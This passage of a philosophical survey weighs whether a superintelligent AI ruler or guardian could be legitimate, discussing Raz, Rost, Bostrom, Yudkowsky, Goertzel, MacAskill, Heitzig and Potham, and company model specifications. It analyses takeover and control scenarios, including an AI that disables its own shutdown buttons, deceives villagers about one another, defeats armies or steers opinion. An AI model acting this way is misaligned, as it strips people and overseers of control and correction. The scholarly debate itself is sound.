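Joseph Raz's account of authority is the most favourable to an AI ruler. According to his service conception, an authority is legitimate if people do better, by reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its instructions than when they rely on their own judgement. Suppose a woman has good reason to save enough for her old age, and she picks a suitable pension 60 percent of the time on her own and 90 percent of the time when she follows the AI's instructions. Then the AI has authority over her choice of pension, and she doesn't need to understand how it reached its instructions.

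This gives the AI less power than it first appears to. Having authority on pensions does not give the AI authority on medicine, and even on pensions it may have none over an expert who chooses as well as it does. Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Marriage is an obvious example. If the basic laws of a country are another, the service conception gives the AI no authority over them, however good its record is. So Raz's account does not settle whether self-government matters in itself, because one has to know the answer already to apply the account.

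People also need a way to tell whether the AI serves them better than they would serve themselves. Rost thinks they could judge this from its record if it were only moderately more capable than they are, as they already judge central banks. With a much more capable ruler, they may not be able to work out what would have happened without it, and it could influence the figures they use to judge it.

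The worry that people cannot verify a ruler's results is more serious for some results than for others. People know whether they are hungry, and parents know whether their children survive. But if the ruler claims that it has prevented a war, or that a sacrifice now will bring benefits in eighty years, nobody else may be able to confirm it.

### Whether popular approval would be enough

A defender of the AI ruler might answer these objections by asking people what they want. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on surveys in about 70 countries, reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but only about 34 percent trust the companies that make the chatbots.

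People can trust an AI adviser without wanting it to rule. In a later round of the same surveys, 36.6 percent of 1,103 people agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives do. Yet the Collective Intelligence Project found that only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide community matters on their behalf. About half wanted an AI that would help them understand the issues and leave the decisions to them. Almost two thirds said an AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people.

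The survey recruited these respondents online, and 67 percent were under 35, so they were not a representative sample of the world. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans and parole without human supervision. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population but did not select participants at random.

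Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* found that 41 percent of likely American voters under 40 would let an advanced AI control most public policy. The Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sponsored the poll, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the question asked people to assume that AI would continue to improve. AI politicians have done less well in real elections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a candidate who ran as an "AI mayor" in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people. Support for the candidate fell in later elections, to 516 votes in 2022.

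None of these polls is sound enough to show how many people would accept an AI Controller. Even a perfect poll would not solve the main problem, because approval means most when people can withdraw it. Suppose 60 percent of a country votes in 2040 to hand all power to an AI permanently. The other 40 percent never agreed, and by 2120 nearly everyone who voted will be dead, so the people living under the AI will never have had the choice. If the country instead votes again every ten years and the AI leaves when it loses, the people are in charge and the AI is not a Controller.

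A Controller's subjects might still sincerely approve of it in every generation. That would show that they were content, and perhaps that Estlund's demand for an acceptable justification was nearly met. But a ruler much more persuasive than its subjects could win the same approval whether or not it deserved to.

### A ruler nobody can judge

Rost argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over a limited field, such as checking that countries obey treaties. It tries to carry out its task, but human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its authority. It is therefore much weaker than a Controller, and on paper it is not one. Rost judges it by five conditions that people normally expect unelected bodies to meet,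 and adds a sixth, corrigibility, because people must be able to correct a machine or shut it down.

It fails four of them in ways that better technology alone would not fix. These are legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity (the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them well) and resilience. It also fails the other two, accountability and corrigibility, for now, but Rost thinks technical progress might help.

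On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that nobody could follow. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, but required warnings about its limits. The program was a simple statistical model that people could not examine because its developer kept the method secret, so publishing the method would have solved the problem. If a superintelligence governs well because it can think in ways that we can't, publishing its thoughts will not help us follow them, and making it use only reasons we understand would remove its advantage.

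A central bank has several separate checks on it. Even if it explains itself badly, it still has to answer to legislators, who can see whether prices are stable and appoint new directors. Suppose three such checks each miss one serious abuse in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one abuse in a thousand. But if they all depend on the same human ability to tell when something is wrong, a ruler that defeats one may defeat the others too, and all three could miss as many as one in ten. According to Rost, this happens to legitimacy, accountability and non-domination when the ruler is far cleverer than its overseers.

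Subsidiarity and resilience fail for other reasons. Because the superintelligence does almost everything better, elected bodies have good reason to keep giving it more work, until they have little left to do. And if a society depends on one system, a fault in it can bring down everything at once. Rost thinks better institutions might solve these two problems, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory.

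One could object that Rost took the conditions from democratic theory, so an undemocratic ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing unelected bodies have a mixed record when judged by the same conditions, and that central banks do fairly well. This shows that the conditions don't rule out every unelected authority, but it doesn't answer someone who rejects them because only results matter.

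Such a person, a pure consequentialist, could reject some of the six conditions but not all of them.

| Condition | What goes wrong, according to Rost | What a pure consequentialist could say |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People cannot follow the ruler's reasons | Reject it, since good results need no shared reasons |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge the ruler's performance | Keep it as a safeguard |
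| Corrigibility | The ruler must accept limits it could overcome | Keep it as a safeguard |
| Non-domination | The ruler could interfere at will | Reject it, and count only the likely harm |
| Subsidiarity | The ruler's powers keep growing | Reject the claim that local self-rule is valuable in itself |
| Resilience | One failure could bring down everything | Keep it, since it concerns results directly |

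If every outcome is perfect by assumption, a consequentialist can also drop the safeguards, unless they think self-government is part of a good life and so count its absence as a bad outcome.

Outside the thought experiment, nobody can assume perfect outcomes. Rost calls the appeal to results the strongest case for AI government, but argues that it leads to a regress. To know that the results are good, people need independent measures. To know that those measures capture what they care about, they may need the kind of understanding that only the ruler has. A consequentialist deciding whether to hand over power would then have to trust the ruler's own claim that the results would be good.

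## Designs for a powerful guardian that leaves people in charge

People would need to trust a ruler's own account of its results less if they could limit what it did or make it give its power back. Several writers on AI have proposed guardians of this kind. They hope to keep the advantages of a strong controller, such as peace and protection from dangerous inventions, without making everyone else passive. Mill thought a despot who shared decisions would have to either stop being a despot or take the decisions back, and each proposal has to avoid that choice. The proposals can be compared by what people can decide, who can take that power away, and what happens if the designers have made a mistake.

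### A guardian that stays in the background

Bostrom suggests that a singleton, the single highest authority in the world, could be a machine that people hardly notice. It would enforce a few background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, and leave everything else alone. If it only stopped people from building nuclear bombs, they would still vote, take each other to court and change their governments. Bostrom adds that such a machine need not meddle in details or expand its powers, as large bureaucracies tend to do.

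If the guardian stayed in the background, people could decide almost everything except whether to have it. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, so people could not dismiss it unless they had controlled it from the start. They would keep their other powers only as long as it chose not to interfere, which republican philosophers would still call domination.

It is also hard to say where a guardian's background role ends. A machine that guards against engineered viruses might have to watch laboratories, and then the universities that train biologists. If it mistakenly judged some research dangerous and blocked it, people might never get a vaccine they needed. If they could not detect the machine, they might not find out why the research kept failing.

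### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) also imagines a world with a few background rules, but thinks people should be able to learn and understand all of them. He would have an AI work out what humanity would want rather than choose the rules himself, and people might turn out to want a quite different arrangement.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky's AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where these improved versions of people largely agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, gives two examples.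 Nearly everyone might agree that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that. They might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so it would leave those alone.

The AI would consider how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 percent. It would need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Where it could not predict what people would come to want, it would leave the options open and wait for them to decide. So in the town whose residents would come to prefer either trams or wide roads, depending on which the town built, the AI should leave the choice to them.

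Yudkowsky means this only as a starting point. The AI's first job would be to work out what people would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a legislature or nothing at all, in which case it would shut itself down. He regards this as a built-in escape hatch, and thinks humanity would therefore never hand its destiny to "an external god". He expects the system to turn into direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their considered wishes.

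But this scheme gives power to predicted versions of people. Real people's decisions carry some weight, but the AI may overrule them if it predicts that they would later be horrified. Yudkowsky himself warns against treating a friend this way. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. His reasons are that people predict each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives in order to help them. An AI might have neither fault, but Fred would be unable to check that or withdraw the AI's permission to act for him.

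One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a single broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky was undecided about this. Giving people alive today a veto would protect them from a terrible error, but it could also make their prejudices permanent. For example, an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have welcomed the end of slavery but vetoed that future because of interracial marriage.

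The scheme is so complicated that Arbital advises against using it for the first advanced AI anyone builds, and recommends starting with a system that has a limited task. A note that Yudkowsky added to the article in 2023 shows how much damage one wrong rule could do. Bostrom had proposed that competing moral views bargain like parties in a parliament, starting from the outcome they could expect if a lottery picked one of them as dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the heaven others would create is good. Without a bargain, the others could expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. So they would do better to give the 1 percent everything in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery.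 He added that anyone who could overlook such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliable enough to build the system.

### A nanny and a waystation

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) called Yudkowsky's plans far beyond any science in sight and proposed a more modest machine. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would end disease, scarcity and involuntary death, prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, and give up control after at most 200 years. Goertzel dislikes bosses and says part of him rebels against the idea, but he expects technology to let small groups do more and more damage with less and less money and skill. He compares the nanny to government, which he considers unpleasant but better than rule by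 armed gangs.

People under the nanny would have something like a veto, because it would be strongly inhibited from taking any action that "a strong majority of humans" would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. But the nanny would decide what they would oppose, and Goertzel doesn't say how strong the majority must be. If that means two thirds, the nanny could do something that 60 percent of humanity opposed. People also couldn't easily build a replacement, since the nanny would be watching for attempts to do so.

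Goertzel's machine must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI, whereas children with a nanny grow up and take charge of their own lives. One Controller might therefore simply follow another. Goertzel hopes that people will use the two centuries to work out what kind of successor they want. The nanny's medicine might keep some people who had voted in the old democracies alive to help, but they would be badly out of practice at governing themselves.

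Goertzel admits that nobody could specify the nanny's goals precisely. He would tell it to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, and he accepts that it might misunderstand this instruction too, but he argues that the alternatives may be worse. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raise the more damaging objection that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems that stand in the way of a safe superintelligence. If so, people would have to do most of that work before the nanny could give them more time for it. In a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever and so would never give up power.

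In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a temporary state of society, not a temporary ruler. A society in viatopia is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Aiming for viatopia is like climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, which makes sense even for people who don't know where they should end up. MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, in which people choose a destination, usually one that later generations have found appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together and people must choose, for example, between faster cures and more time to prepare.

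MacAskill's provisional list of what viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. A Controller could supply these by itself. But the list also includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. That debate has to be able to change what happens, so a Controller that only listened would not be enough. He does not say who would hold power in the meantime.

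Mistakes should be easier to repair than in a utopia, because nobody has decided the final outcome in advance. But he also wants the arrangement to be hard to overturn, so if the founders had chosen bad rules for the debate, those rules would be hard to change too.

### An AI whose goal is people's power

The designs so far leave people some room to decide, but mostly as a limit on the guardian or as a means to something else. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead propose making people's power the AI's goal. They define power as the ability to bring about a wide range of things a person might want. The AI does not have to know what anyone actually wants.

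To measure a woman's power, the AI estimates her chance of reaching each possible goal if she tried, with a discount for delay. It then squares these chances, so that reliable options count for more, and adds them up. The total, *n*, is roughly the number of options she really has. If she is sure of getting whichever of two jobs she chooses, *n* is 1² + 1², or 2. If she can choose among four jobs but has only an even chance of getting the one she tries for, *n* is 4 × (½)², or 1.

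The AI gives each person a penalty of 1/*n*ᵏ, where *n* is the number of options that person has, and tries to keep the total low, now and in the future. A higher *k* gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose *k* is 1 and two people have two options each, so the total penalty is ½ + ½, or 1. Cutting the first person to one option would raise her penalty alone to 1, so the total would be above 1 however many options the second person gained, and the AI would never make that trade. With three people, this protection fails. The total starts at 1.5, and if the AI cuts one person to a single option and gives the other two eight each, it falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛, or 1.25. To rule out every such trade in a country of a million people, *k* would have to be about 20, and the AI would then ignore almost everyone except those with the least power.

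An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), tested the idea in a small simulated world. A simulated person behind a locked door wanted to reach a particular square, but the AI did not know which one. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way. This illustrates help without paternalism well, but the simulation had only one person and so involved no politics.

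Heitzig and Potham also work out how such an AI would treat orders. If people sometimes give the wrong order by accident, the AI has a reason to ask for confirmation. In their example, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten. Asking her once to confirm raises the chance that the AI does what she meant from 90 percent to about 99 percent, and asking a second time would not be worth the delay. The AI would also make binding promises where it could, since people plan better when they know how it will react. Olson's kings could not make their promises binding, even when they would have gained by it.

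The results about switching the AI off are less comforting. Heitzig and Potham imagine one person, an AI that helps her, a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive her of its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects her to use it too often, or if she would be much less powerful without its help. A superintelligence might help people more than anything before it, so by this reasoning people would be least able to pause the most capable guardian.

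The AI might also deceive people about one another. For example, if villagers would overfish a lake because each expects the others to, the AI could increase their long-term power by falsely convincing each that the others were fishing less. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what is true. They also warn that errors in the AI's model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking", and call for independent critics to look for ways the approach could fail.

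### Who should be able to correct the guardian

All these proposals face a problem described in the essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026). Democracy relies on a balance in which no single person or group can do too much damage. A superintelligence could end that balance even if it worked as its makers intended. Suppose the head of an AI project at a military research agency refused to give up control of a superintelligence. The president could send the army, but the AI could defeat it, and Congress could do even less. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to.

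The essay describes two ways people might stay in charge. AI might improve slowly, with each new generation shared among many people and too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. But today's leading systems need enormous computers, and distributing the systems widely would make misuse easier. Alternatively, the AI itself might protect democracy by refusing any order that violated people's liberties.

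This second way leads to a dilemma. If the AI is corrigible, the people who can correct it can also order it to stop protecting democracy. If nobody can change it on this point, that misuse is impossible, but so is fixing a mistake in how its designers defined democracy. Even with a perfect definition, the AI would stop people from ever moving to a better form of government.

Readers of the essay offered several replies:

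- **A corrigible assistant could design the protector.** People would keep control of an AI researcher and have it build the system that nobody can change. The essay's author answered that they would then have to trust the assistant, so the difficulty has only moved.
- **Several superintelligences could watch each other.** This would help if no one system got far ahead, which is the balance of power the essay expects to lose.
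- **The people in charge might not seize power.** Oppenheimer built the atomic bomb and did not take over the country. But he handed it to a government, and the same reader worried that the 95 percent of people who are not American would have no say in what a government did with superintelligence.
- **Voting would mean little anyway.** A superintelligence could steer public opinion wherever it liked without breaking a law. An AI that respected people would choose not to, the author replied, but then its restraint would be doing the work and not the vote.

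None of these removes the dilemma, but it is less severe if correcting the AI is hard but not impossible, like changing a country's constitution. Suppose a change to the AI needs the agreement of several people, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of wanting to misuse it and a 70 percent chance of recognising a real error. If they judge independently, the odds are as follows.

| Who must agree | Chance that misuse gets through | Chance of correcting a real error |
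|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 70% |
| Five out of nine | about 0.1% | 90% |
| All nine | one in a billion | 4% |

Requiring five of the nine to agree is better than relying on one person on both counts. Requiring all nine to agree comes close to the AI that nobody can change. These numbers are invented, and they would be much too optimistic if one president appointed all nine or if the AI could persuade them. The nine would also be the Controller unless the public could replace them.

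AI systems can be obedient to different degrees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill describes a range from an AI that, like a hammer, can be used for good or harm, to one that has entirely its own goals. He wants something in between. A hammer-like AI might be the safest, since a system without goals has no reason to seize power. But he notes that AI systems learn from text written by people who have goals, so they may pick up goals even if no one intends it. It might then be safer to give them a broad goal, such as keeping power widely distributed and leaving humans in charge.

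### Whether anybody should be in charge

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considers how people might live once AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply. One possibility he mentions, alongside a universal basic income, is an economy of AI systems that gives people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He says the AI's judgement would ultimately derive from human values, and warns that all such ideas have many possible problems.

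Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, replied in *All Watched Over* (2026) that this makes the AI a parent who rewards and punishes its human children, and so something close to a benevolent dictator. That description is fair, if a little hard on a suggestion Amodei made so tentatively. Barak argues that no single entity should be in charge, whether a government, a careful company or a well-behaved AI. However good a model's personality is, he writes, it is "never a substitute for our democratic process". He credits the success of the United States to checks and balances, since not all of its presidents were saints or geniuses.

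Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the dangers are real. But Soviet spies were also real in the McCarthy era, as were terrorists when the American government was secretly collecting its citizens' data, and he thinks people later saw that they had given up too much freedom in response. He also raises a serious objection to Goertzel's nanny: he doubts that a period of central control would lead to a decentralised future, because violent revolutions so often end in authoritarian rule. Barak says less about what would stop a small group with a powerful AI from making a weapon, so his view still seems to need at least a narrow common authority.

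Others think that people are not fit to run the world and a capable AI would leave each person freer than human institutions could. Every institution restricts people, partly because it can't tell in advance who will do harm. A city may ban all fireworks because the police can't watch every garden. An AI that could catch a stray rocket in time might let everybody have fireworks. On this view, if the AI handed control back to human governments, the bans would return and individuals would lose freedom.

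One answer is that people can only choose whether to build something and delegate power to it, not whether to be governed by a benevolent god. If they are too foolish to govern, they may also be too foolish to delegate well. It would make more sense to rely on AI where it is dependable and on people where it is not. The argument about fireworks also concerns private liberty, whereas Barak is defending people's power over their rulers. An AI could increase that liberty while ending that power, so both sides could be right about the facts.

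*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively help people to flourish, but that users and communities should decide what flourishing means. For example, a gambler might choose an assistant that holds him to his savings plan. He has agreed to that guidance, whereas a company that chose the plan for him would be imposing it. The paper also proposes many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. This works well for personal advice, since the gambler can switch to another assistant, but less well for national defence, since people in one country cannot each choose a different army.

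### What the companies have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's AI models should behave. Its aims include empowering users and developers and preventing serious harm. It does not simply tell models to do good, because benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. If models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everybody, as a benevolent ruler would.

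When it was unclear how the Model Spec applied, OpenAI wanted the broad aims in the preamble to help settle the question. A model might therefore have to judge what would benefit people, but only in those cases.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI, Claude. Like Hadshar, it warns that AI could let people seize power without the soldiers and officials they once needed. It says Claude should therefore refuse to help them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether those seeking it use fair methods, answer to courts, elections or a free press, and act openly.

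The constitution also tells Claude not to resist legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down. It may object and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. This is a sensible response to the corrigibility dilemma, because an AI that only refuses cannot take over, and its developers can still fix their mistakes. But the developers can also use that control to train the AI to stop refusing. MacAskill points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that even at the leading companies, only a few people are mainly responsible for an AI's character, and the public has no vote on who those people answer to.
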